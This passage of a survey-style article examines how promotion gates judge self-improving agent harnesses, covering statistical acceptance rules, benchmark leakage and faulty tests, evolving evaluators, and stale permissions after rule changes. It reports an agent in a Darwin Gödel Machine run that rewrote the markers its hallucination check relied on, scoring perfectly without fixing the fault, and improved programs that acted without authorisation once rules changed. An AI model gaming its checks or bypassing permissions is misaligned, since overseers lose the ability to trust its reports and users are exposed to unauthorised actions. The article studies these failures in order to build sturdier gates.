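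Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, use a simpler check. They divide the benchmark tasks into two sets. The agent reads its failures on the first set and proposes edits to its own harness, but it never sees its work on the second. For each candidate, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the change in the number of passes on the two sets, with two attempts per task. The gate accepts the candidate if

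Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

This rule is only slightly stricter than a single comparison. If a change has no effect and the two results vary independently, the score on each set will hold steady or rise slightly more than half the time, so the change will pass slightly more than a quarter of the time. The rule also compares only totals, so a candidate that fixes eight tasks and breaks eight others in the first set will pass if its total in the second rises by one.

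Self-Harness improved the scores on both sets for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The gate rejects any edit that lowers either score, which makes such consistent gains less impressive. The second set's scores also help to choose the edits, so it is not a held-out test. Some gains are far too large to be luck, such as the rise from 44.4% to 85.0% for the model GLM-5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several applications. Others are tiny, such as GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the second set of SWE-bench Verified, which is one extra success in 66 attempts.

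When several edits pass in the same round, Self-Harness merges them, and its published procedure has no separate acceptance test for the combination. Two edits that are harmless alone may conflict when an agent follows both. The harness of Tayebati and colleagues guards against this by replaying its stored cases with all the active rules in force. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate than their comparison of pass rates.

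A gate can also check solved tasks one by one. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HarnessX that looks for regressions on previously solved tasks. If an agent repeats a past success 95% of the time, even an unchanged version has less than a 3% chance of repeating all of 70 past successes. The gate must therefore allow some losses and include a rule for how many are acceptable.

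### The Two-Gate rule

Cai and colleagues derive an answer by separating the incumbent's failures from its successes. Let J be an agent's average reward over its users' tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, J is the success rate. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Let L be the candidate's gain on tasks the incumbent fails, measured as a share of all tasks. If 300 of 1,000 tasks fail and the candidate fixes 60 of them, L is 0.06.
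2. The remaining share of tasks, 1 − Z, consists of those the incumbent handles, which Cai and colleagues call retained tasks. The overall change is

   J(candidate) − J(incumbent) = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on retained tasks)

3. Let D be the average size of the change on retained tasks, counting gains and losses alike. In the worst case, every change is a loss, so

   J(candidate) − J(incumbent) ≥ L − (1 − Z)D

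If the incumbent succeeds on a task 60% of the time, the task counts in both groups, with a weight of 0.4 among the failures and 0.6 among the retained tasks.

The gate does not know L, D or Z exactly. It has estimates L̂, D̂ and Ẑ, which may be wrong by up to ε_L, ε_D and ε_Z. The Two-Gate rule sets a required gain τ and an allowed change δ and accepts a candidate only if

L̂ ≥ τ and D̂ ≤ δ

and if the guaranteed gain Δ is positive:

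Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

Here δ is the allowed change, not Wu and colleagues' error budget. The formula for Δ uses the worst case for each error: the true gain is smaller than measured, the true change on retained tasks is larger, and there are more retained tasks to lose.

Suppose the company's failure rate is 0.30, the required gain is 0.06 and the allowed change is 0.05. The guarantee then depends on how precisely the company can measure.

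| Size of each error term | Calculation | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 − 0.70 × 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.005 | 0.06 − 0.005 − 0.705 × 0.055 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 − 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.07 | −0.010 |

With perfect measurement, 1,000 tasks would bring at least 60 new successes and at most 35 losses, for a net gain of at least 25. With measurement errors of 0.02, a net gain is no longer guaranteed, so the gate must reject every candidate. Even a high score doesn't help, because the formula uses the required gain, not the measured one. The company would have to raise the required gain above 0.070 or test more tasks.

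The example treats the error terms as equal to keep the arithmetic simple, but in the paper's formulas ε_L and ε_D are both larger than ε_Z. Reducing ε_Z, the error in the failure rate, to 0.02 takes about 4,600 tasks at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 0.005 takes about 74,000, if the tasks are independent. Reducing ε_D takes far more data because its formula requires a precise success rate for every task. To bring ε_D down to 0.02 in this example, the company would have to run each test task more than 37,000 times with each version. These formulas hold however much the results vary, and sharper methods would need fewer runs, but no company could apply this version of the rule to a nightly update.

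Noise also inflates D̂ because the rule counts gains and losses alike. If the company runs a task once with each version, and the task succeeds 70% of the time, the two results will differ 42% of the time even if the versions are identical. Repeating the task reduces this false change, but slowly.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the problem on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks. Three methods of generating edits produced 96 outputs each. With 48 test tasks in each of four settings, a related gate accepted two of the 288 outputs. Repeated runs on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of each method's outputs had met the target, though these estimates have wide margins. One rejected edit had an estimated gain of 0.146 on failed tasks, well above the required 0.05, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038. Additional runs later supported an overall gain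 of at least 0.056 on the second set of tasks, which indicates that the gate had rejected a useful change for lack of evidence.

That experiment tests how well a gate can recognise its target but provides little evidence about whether the target guarantees improvement. It allowed an average change of 0.50 on retained tasks. With a required gain of 0.05, the formula guarantees an overall improvement only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

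### Repeated updates and the performance ceiling

If every accepted change has a positive guaranteed gain, the gains add up. Cai and colleagues show that after K steps, with probability of at least 1 − β,

J(final agent) − J(first agent) ≥ the sum of Δ over all accepted changes

The condition is that the chances of a measurement failure at each step add up to no more than β. This accumulation theorem does not require the steps to be independent, which matters because each new agent helps produce the next candidate. If the company accepts three changes with guarantees of 0.016, 0.015 and 0.014, its success rate rises from 70% to at least 74.5%, unless one of the measurements was wrong. To keep β at 5% over 100 steps, the company can allow each step a 0.05% chance of failure. By the same formula as before, this takes a little over twice as many tasks per step as a 5% chance would.

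The theorem guarantees only the gains already accepted, not further ones. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update succeeds but leaves an agent that can no longer produce an acceptable change. A gate that evaluates candidates only by task performance would not detect this loss.

The rule also has a ceiling. As the success rate rises, fewer failures remain to fix, while the rule still allows for a loss on all the tasks that work. If the reward is simply success or failure, L cannot exceed Z, and a guaranteed gain requires

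Z > (1 − Z)δ + measurement error

With δ = 0.05 and perfect measurement, the rule accepts no changes once the success rate reaches 95.2%. With a total measurement error of 0.03, that limit falls to 92.4%. A smaller δ would raise the limit, but the company would then need more precise tests to show that a candidate stays within δ.

The rule itself causes this ceiling, so reaching it does not mean that the agent has stopped improving. Suppose an agent succeeds on 96% of tasks, and a candidate fixes half of the remaining failures without breaking anything. The true gain is 0.02, but the Two-Gate rule subtracts 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 for losses that did not occur. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, Measured-margin, which subtracts the candidate's measured losses plus an allowance for error. With precise enough measurement, it would accept this candidate. Measured-margin also ignores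 gains on retained tasks, which Two-Gate counts as a risk.

Under both rules, smaller gains take more tasks to verify. In an ordinary paired test, halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it, so a loop where each gain is half the last needs about four times as much testing each round. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, 7,200 paired tasks are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a five-point gain at the 5% level, while a one-point gain takes 180,000. The company's agents handle 2,000 tasks a day. If the company reran every one of them with both versions, it could confirm a five-point gain in four days and a one-point gain in three months.

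Let u be the gap between the current average reward and a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, for any validation method with a fixed failure rate, the number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u in the worst case, so halving the gap at least doubles the runs needed. Their own testing design needs roughly 1/u⁴ runs, or 16 times as many each time the gap halves. The growth rate for the most efficient possible method lies somewhere between these two.

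### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematics holds only under conditions that a working system may not meet. The test tasks must represent the users' tasks, and the failures used to write a candidate must be separate from those used to judge it. SkillClaw breaks the second condition because it takes both sets of failures from the same day's sessions. After each acceptance, the company must also collect new records of successes and failures, because the old ones describe the previous incumbent and were used to choose its replacement.

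The main theorems assume that the mix of tasks stays the same whichever agent is in use. A better search tool may break this assumption by encouraging people to give the agents harder questions. Cai and colleagues offer a correction, but to use it before a release, the company would have to know how far the mix could shift. A change in conditions after the release can also make an accepted result out of date.

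The reward must also reflect what users want. If it can misstate the true value of an agent's work by up to ε, the guaranteed gain in true value falls by 2ε. In the worked example, an error of 0.0125 in the reward would reduce the guaranteed gain from 0.025 to zero, even with perfect measurement. A gate that rewards only task completion can do much worse, because it may give full marks to a skill that also leaks passwords.

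Finally, the guarantee covers only the average over all tasks. An allowed change of 0.05 lets a group that makes up a tenth of the retained tasks lose up to half of its expected reward if results on the other tasks do not change. The 20 agents that work on the company's old codebase could be such a group. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter limit that protects every group above a chosen size, but protecting groups of a tenth or more can take about ten times as many observations for the same precision.

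## Why a change can pass its benchmark and still do harm

More test runs reduce the noise in a benchmark score, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. An improver may raise the score without doing the task, or fit a component to one set of tasks. The tasks themselves may be faulty, and the average score can rise even when some dependent agents do much worse.

### Raising the score without doing the task

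Suppose the company counts a search as failed when the search tool returns an error message, and it tells the maintainer to reduce failures. The maintainer could repair the faults that cause the errors, or it could make the tool return an empty list whenever something goes wrong. The second change would reduce the error rate to zero, but the 200 agents would treat a crashed search as evidence that the code they need does not exist.

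Zhang and colleagues ran into a real case in a side experiment where they wanted the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. When the record of a task grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes invented tool results. In one example, without calling any tool, it wrote out a test command and a report that all six tests had passed.

The agent's code wrote special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for inventing no results and, if it passed that check, a second for using tools in every call to the model.

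The run lasted 150 rounds and produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Edits leading to it had improved the records of tool use and deleted results that the code identified as invented. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The second replaced the markers with what a comment in the code called a "structured format", although the instructions had said not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found nothing even when the model invented a result.

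The researchers monitored code changes during their runs and kept every version in the archive. They found that agent 114 had not solved the problem, and the saved edit showed how it had got past the check. They mention no automatic alarm, so the discovery seems to have depended on people investigating despite a perfect score. A larger test would not have exposed the failure, because the agent would have scored just as well on 3,000 tasks as on three.

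The agent may not have meant to evade the check. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from it, and the change looks like routine tidying. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep such an edit regardless of intent. Hiding the functions did help, since agents gamed the check this way more often when they could see them. But the measurement also depended on the markers, which were in code that the agent could edit.

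A better remedy is for the isolated environment that runs the commands to keep its own log, and for the check to compare the agent's claims with that log. Editing the agent's own records would then not affect the check. Zelikman and colleagues similarly moved resource limits out of the code that their improver rewrote.

The check should also cover the result that matters to users. Agent 96's method is useful if it deletes an invented test report before the agent relies on it. If it removes the report only from the log, the fault remains and is harder to see. Running the real tests on the agent's finished work would distinguish these two cases.

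### How feedback leaks the test into a component

An improver that can read its failed test tasks may write the answers into the component. Suppose one test task involves exporting invoices, and the improver adds a rule that ranks the billing folder first whenever a query contains "export". The task now passes, but agents looking for any other kind of export get billing code first.

Test information can also leak when the improver sees only scores. If it keeps each edit that raises the score on the same 20 tasks, the component adapts to the peculiarities of those tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that answers questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that mixes useful paragraphs with distracting ones. In each round, the loop changed either the rule for selecting paragraphs or the agent's memory of earlier tasks. It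 used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to decide which to accept. Averaged over five runs, the gain on those questions reached 24.4 points, but the gain on 100 separate test questions was smaller.

The experiment was a stress test, with few questions and a gate that accepted any increase in score, so it does not show how large the problem usually is. Other work suggests the problem is common. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on limiting overfitting in harness improvement, reports that earlier methods kept little of their gain on held-out tasks and that several ended below the harness they started from. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) cites a benchmark study, HarnessOpt-Bench, in which the best score seen during a search usually exceeded the chosen harness's test score. But overfitting does not cancel every gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent doubled the starting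 agent's score on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its search.

Machine-learning competitions faced this problem before agents did. Teams submit solutions repeatedly, using each one's score on hidden data to adjust the next. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 70, the leaderboard still shows 70 after a submission that scores 70.4, so the team cannot build on tiny differences that may be noise.

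This protection weakens as more participants use the same test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data required grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the tolerated error. Ten improvers with separate accounts would need about ten times as much data as one, and halving the tolerated error would take about eight times as much.

The *reusable holdout* returns more information but adds noise to it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's average score on development data with its average on hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the development score, which the improver could have calculated itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. The threshold is noisy too, and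 the algorithm limits how often it reveals a discrepancy. The noise provides *differential privacy*, meaning that replacing any one hidden task would barely change the probability of any answer, so an improver can learn very little about individual tasks.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes REUSE, a gate for self-improving agents that gives the improver only the decision of which candidate, if any, it accepted, without scores. The improver can study failures on separate development data. Unlike the error budget of Wu and colleagues, REUSE does not need new test draws for each candidate.

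Even decisions reveal something, so REUSE allows for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. Let *K* be the number of candidates per round and *p* the number accepted before round *t*. The accepted candidates could have come from any *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have been any of *K*, which gives C(*t* − 1, *p*) × Kᵖ possible histories. (C counts the ways to choose the rounds.) Once the history is fixed, the hidden tasks have no further influence on the next candidates. REUSE divides its total error level α among all these cases, so one comparison gets

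δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is 0.16% in the first round. By round 100, after five acceptances, it is about 6 × 10⁻²¹. The required gain changes much less, because it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ. If the hidden test has 10,000 tasks and the two versions disagree on a tenth of them, the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect rises from about 1.2 percentage points in the first round to 3.1 in round 100. With 2,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, it rises from 2.7 points to 6.9.

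Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in 200-round searches for a better program to classify types of forest cover. They ran 30 searches with 2,000 hidden examples and 30 with 10,000, then checked the accepted changes on 50,000 other examples. Under competing rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final programs came within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. Labelled examples are easy to get in this kind of problem. If a company's test had only a few dozen long agent tasks, REUSE would reject almost every change.

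Small hidden tests are common in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that hides the test cases from the agents making improvements and extracts only an overall pass rate after each round. Most of its hidden tests contain four to eight cases, which the paper acknowledges can reveal little beyond gross failure. Its strongest evidence comes from a suite with 19 hidden cases, where the pass rate rose by 10.5 points, close to the 11.1-point rise on the 81 visible cases. The paper considers coincidence unlikely, but the rise on the hidden cases is a net gain of only two. Even if those were the only two results that changed, a candidate with no real improvement would gain both by chance a quarter of the time.

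### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

Secrecy and limited feedback don't help if the tasks are faulty. Several systems in earlier sections, including SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, relied on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's repair to an open-source project passes if it satisfies tests based on the project's original repair and does not break older tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select the 500 in the benchmark.

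OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one test imports a function named get_annotation, although the task description does not mention that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

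About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%, or about 96 failures, most of which may have been on faulty tasks. This is a particular problem for improvers because they usually start from failures. They may look for weaknesses in a component that worked correctly, and could raise the score by helping agents guess what a hidden test expects.

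Models may also have seen a benchmark's answers in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered nearly impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. An edit that encourages a model to recall a public project's later history could raise its benchmark score without helping it on a company's private code.

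These faults do not overturn the earlier results. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same model throughout its search, so the first agent could draw on the same memorised answers as the last. Its best score, 50%, was also well below the level at which most failures are on faulty tasks. Differences of a few points between strong agents are harder to trust.

OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the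 benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Some of these tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair. In a promotion gate, a weak test is more dangerous than an overly strict one because it can let a defective change reach every dependent agent, whereas the strict test may block a useful change. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Agents can help find faulty tasks, but in this audit they missed many that had weak tests.

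Tasks that no version can pass do less harm, but they waste test runs. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a company needs about 43% more tasks to measure a change with the same precision.

An audit of failures alone will rarely find tests that are too weak, so a company should also inspect successes. It should run several known solutions through each test to check that correct ones pass even when written in different ways, and that deliberately incomplete ones fail. OpenAI recommends having experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for evaluation. Keeping these private also makes models less likely to train on the answers. Such tasks cost more than ones collected automatically from public projects, but the expense is easier to justify for a gate that controls hundreds of agents.

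### Losses behind a rising average

As with the ranking rule that hurt the 20 agents on the old codebase, a rising average can hide a loss. If the success rate rises by 4 points on 90% of tasks and falls by 20 on the other 10%, the average change is

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 points

Out of 2,000 tasks a day, the larger group gains 72 successes and the smaller group loses 40. A gate that checks only the average will accept the change, and more data will make acceptance more certain.

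Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine only on Python tasks from Polyglot. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python than one evolved on all the benchmark's languages, but worse at the others. At a company that works mostly in Python, the Python specialist could score higher on average. The specialist still outperformed the starting agent in the other languages, so users of those languages would have seen a smaller improvement rather than a loss.

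To prevent hidden losses, a company can report results for each group of dependent agents and set a maximum loss for each. Each group then needs enough tests of its own. In a random sample of 100 tasks, only about ten would come from the smaller group. If each version runs separately on those ten tasks, and the true success rate falls from 70% to 50%, the standard deviation of the measured difference is about 21 points, as large as the loss. With 100 tasks from that group, the standard deviation falls to about 7 points, and the loss becomes easy to detect.

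The company also has to choose the right groups. Dividing agents by model or codebase is a sensible start, but the harm may depend on a feature that nobody recorded. Reviewers can look for such features in the tasks that the incumbent solved and the candidate failed.

### Testing a component inside its agents

A search tool can pass a test run on it alone and still make the agents that use it perform worse. For example, a version that returns 20 passages is more likely to include the right one than a version that returns five. This may help an agent with a large context window, but if the window is small, the extra passages may push out the agent's instructions or the fault report.

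A harness can also help an agent under one setting and not under another. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports this for evolved coding agents built on GPT-6 Astra. The researchers compared HGM-H, a search with a fixed evaluator, with their own system, in which the evaluator also changes. Both searches ran the agents at low reasoning effort, which limits how much the model reasons before it acts. The researchers then tested the best harness from each search at three effort levels on held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects.

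| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Best HGM-H harness | Best Red Queen harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The HGM-H harness scored 6.2 points above the standard harness at low effort but 0.9 points below it at high effort. That small loss could be noise. The drop in advantage is clearer, because the Red Queen harness's lead also shrank, from 13.3 points to 2.7. A company that tested either harness only at low effort would overestimate how much it helps agents at high effort.

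Changes to different components can also interfere with each other. Suppose an agent can hold 100 pages of text, and its task takes up 60, search results 15 and memories 15. One update adds ten pages of search results, and another adds ten pages of memories. Either update fits on its own, but if the company releases both, the agent needs 110 pages and loses ten. In the HotpotQA experiment, the paragraphs and memories also shared one limit on text, but the experiment did not measure how much of the overfitting came from their competing for space.

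Let Δ(A) and Δ(B) be the gains from two changes tested separately, and Δ(A+B) the gain from both together. Their interaction is

I = Δ(A+B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

If one change adds 3 points and the other adds 2, but together they reduce the success rate by 4 points, then I is −9. Both tests measured their changes correctly, but each ran with the old version of the other component, a combination the agents no longer use.

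The company only needs to test the combination of changes it intends to release. Testing every combination would be impractical, since ten pending changes can combine in 1,023 ways. If the intended combination fails, engineers can split it into halves and test each half to find the conflict. Where different teams own the components, they also need a shared release queue, so that each test includes the changes already accepted. Otherwise two teams could each test against yesterday's system and release on the same night, without having tested their changes together.

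### Whether the evaluator should improve as well

A fixed test becomes less useful as agents learn to game it or approach its maximum score. Iacob and colleagues argue that evaluators should therefore improve alongside the agents they judge. They also note that many kinds of work have no benchmark. For example, developers can use records of past decisions to test whether a reviewer agent judges papers as people do, but there is no automatic test for whether a newly written paper is good. A trained reviewer agent could make that judgment.

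The system divides the search into periods called epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent. The system also develops possible replacements for that evaluator and tests them on a *ground-truth anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the epoch, a candidate replaces the evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.

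The comparison scores each evaluator by a cautious estimate of its accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S is the number of correct judgements and F the number of errors. An evaluator with eight correct judgements out of ten scores about 0.53, while one with 75 out of 100 scores about 0.67, so a short lucky run is not enough to win the comparison.

When the evaluator changes, the system erases the grades that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest, such as results from executable tests. It regrades old work only when the search returns to it. Each epoch is longer than the last, and if each ends after twice as many evaluations as the one before, the total regrading is at most twice the number of original evaluations.

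The clearest evidence for this approach comes from coding, because the results there were measured on fixed tests that played no part in the search. On DeepSWE at low effort, the Red Queen harness scored 7.1 points higher than the HGM-H harness. The percentages suggest about 112 test attempts, which would make the difference eight successes. On Polyglot, the lead was only 1.8 points, although the search also used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

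The main objection is that scores are no longer directly comparable when the evaluator changes. Suppose one reviewer accepts 60% of a writer agent's papers, and a new reviewer accepts 45% of the papers from its next version. The writer may have become worse, or the new reviewer may be stricter. In the writing experiment, one AI reviewer accepted 5% of the papers from the best Red Queen writer, while another accepted 86%. That writer's average acceptance rate across four AI reviewers was 40.5%, compared with 21.8% for the HGM-H writer, but no person judged the papers.

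Iacob and colleagues accept that scores from different epochs are comparable only if they use the same anchor. For writers and provers, which have no anchor of their own, they name a best agent for each epoch and compare those agents using outside judges. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish *bounded* improvement, which a fixed external evaluator measures, from *open-ended* improvement, in which the criteria also change and no fixed reference remains. The Red Queen system falls between the two because its evaluators change but the examples used to choose them stay the same.

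Even with a fixed anchor, a reviewer can misjudge new kinds of work. The HGM-H reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human papers. To correct this, the researchers rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones. But half the human papers had originally been accepted, so the reviewer reached similar rates partly by rejecting too many human papers. Equal rates are also a fair target only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody had established.

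The results for mathematical proofs show why the final judge should be independent. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and a human-designed system averaged 4.07. When the researchers removed their own evolved grader from the panel, the evolved prover's average fell to 4.03 and the human-designed system's rose to 4.08. The evolved prover also received full marks less often, on 48.3% of proofs compared with 55.0%. These differences are within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show that the evolved prover was better.

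Agents and evaluators can also share faults. In the DeepSWE search, 83% of accepted edits changed code that both the coder and the reviewer used. Such an edit may improve both, but it may also introduce a mistake into both the work and its review. Freezing the active evaluator delays this risk until the evaluator is next replaced.

Evolving evaluators are therefore better suited to guiding a search than to approving a release. A company can let them suggest and rank candidates, then use a fixed outside test to decide whether to promote one. When that test needs replacing, the company can run both the incumbent component and the candidate on the old and new tests. Suppose the incumbent scores 70% on the old test and 62% on the new one, while the candidate scores 74% and 67%. The incumbent's eight-point drop comes from the change of test, since the component is the same, and the candidate is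 ahead on both tests.

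## What happens to accepted changes when conditions change

A promotion gate tests a candidate on particular tasks, with particular models and permissions, alongside the other components in use at the time. Passing shows only that the candidate was acceptable under those conditions. If they change, the accepted version may become less useful or even unsafe without anyone editing it.

Sometimes an accepted change still helps under new conditions, but by less. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent improve the harness of a coding agent that ran GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. At the next higher reasoning setting, the new harness added 2.3 points instead of 7.3. The time limits suited the original setting, and more attempts exceeded them when the model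 reasoned for longer.

A shift in the mix of tasks has a limited effect on an agent's success rate. If users replace 3% of their usual tasks with others, the rate can fall by at most three percentage points. Cai and colleagues add up these shifts over all updates and subtract the sum from the total gain that their Two-Gate rule guarantees. The effect of a change in the task's rules has no such limit, because it can make a previously correct action wrong on every task.

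### A saved permission that becomes wrong

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied rule changes using small programs that may act only with permission. In one task, asking a service for permission costs 12 units and the protected action costs 1. An improver told to cut costs can save the service's answer and reuse it while the version number of the user's access token stays the same. Looking up that number costs 1 unit, so ten actions cost 32 units with this shortcut instead of 130. The number changes whenever the token's own permission changes, so the shortcut is safe and passes the tests.

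The service then introduces delegated permission, under which a token is valid only while an earlier grant remains in force. If someone revokes that grant, the token loses its authority but keeps its version number. Because the number hasn't changed, the optimised program reuses the saved answer and acts without permission. The original program queries the service every time, so it still gets the right answer.

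Zhang and colleagues used three models as improvers: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder. Each worked through 24 separate histories that began with a correct program. In every generation, the improver wrote two candidates, which had to pass the full test suite before they could replace the current program. After four generations, the researchers either added delegated permission or let a resource's security classification rise above a token's clearance. No earlier test had included either rule. A simulator determined whether each request was permitted and logged every protected action, so a program could neither hide an unauthorised action nor pass by refusing everything.

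Immediately after the rules changed, 22 of the 24 GPT-5.6 Sol programs acted without authority. The Claude programs did not, but they tended to miss permitted work. The Qwen programs and all 72 unmodified originals stayed correct. The improvers had instructions to preserve authorisation, and nobody attacked the system. Because the new rules directly affect saved permissions, the 22 of 24 result is not an estimate of how often accepted optimisations fail in general.

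The faults were easy to repair once the loop had the new rules and matching tests. When it kept editing the current program and accepted only versions that passed the new tests, no unsafe program was in use from the next generation on. Loops that relied on old test results did much worse.

### Old scores that keep a faulty version in use

Many improvement loops, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep an archive of earlier versions and their scores. After a rule change, those scores still reflect the old rules. Zhang and colleagues ran another 48 histories with OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code, and with three functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each the improver in half of them, and the rules changed after eight rounds. The researchers then picked the best program from each archive both by its stored score and by its result on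 the current tests.

In 22 of the 48 histories, an unsafe program had the highest stored score, and it still ranked first after 100 rounds. Each of those histories also contained a correct program. In one, a program from round 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero under the new rules. Correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 ranked below it because nobody had updated its score.

To measure the effect of rescoring, the researchers ran two copies of each history from round 20 to round 60. One copy kept the stored scores, and the other began by rescoring every archived program on the current tests. The search tests in the table covered the new rules. The improver never saw the independent tests, which combined events in other ways.

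| Final programs in 48 histories | Stored scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the search tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the search tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on the independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on the independent tests | 6 | 43 |

In the archive described above, rescoring put the program from round 13 into use before the improver had written any new code.

One of the three remaining unsafe programs saved a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission change, a fresh check for request A updated the shared number, so the program treated its old answer for request B as current and reused it. The tests used in the search did not include this sequence. New edits can also bring a fault back. In one longer history, selecting programs by the current tests produced a correct program at round 20, an unsafe one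 at round 63, a correct one at round 68 and another unsafe one at round 93.

All 22 persistent failures occurred in histories with GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 24 histories, built on the real permission-checking library Casbin, reusing stored scores left 12 unsafe programs in use, and these failures occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither experiment had any such failures when current tests were used, so the weakness comes from reusing old scores rather than from one particular model.

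A test result should therefore expire when something it depends on changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each test used and retesting when a relevant dependency changes. For the company's code-search tool, the record would also list the models and other components in the test. Noticing the change is harder. In the experiment, new tests arrived together with the new rules, but a company's permission service could change months before anyone writes a test for the change.

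### The version in use and the version to edit

An improvement loop has to choose which version the dependent agents use and which version the improver starts from, and the two can differ. In the first 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues varied which of the two had to pass the current tests. In an archive-based loop without retesting, an unsafe program was in use after 132 of 432 selections. Retesting only the improver's starting version did not change that number. Retesting only the version in use reduced it to zero, although the improver still started from an unsafe program 46 times. Retesting the version in use also increased the number of test runs by 23%.

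The starting version affects how soon a faulty program is repaired. In another experiment, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder tried to repair 42 faulty programs that they had written earlier. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, compared with one when they edited the original. Both groups of candidates had to pass the same tests, and the loop did not put the original itself into use. The original is probably a better starting point because it still contains the check that the faulty version lost.

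Stronger improvers depended less on which version they started from. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs from either starting point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on one program when it edited the faulty version.

### When every version fails

Many loops keep the current version of a component when no candidate passes the tests. This is sensible if the current version works, but if it has failed the same tests, rejecting every candidate leaves a component with a known fault running.

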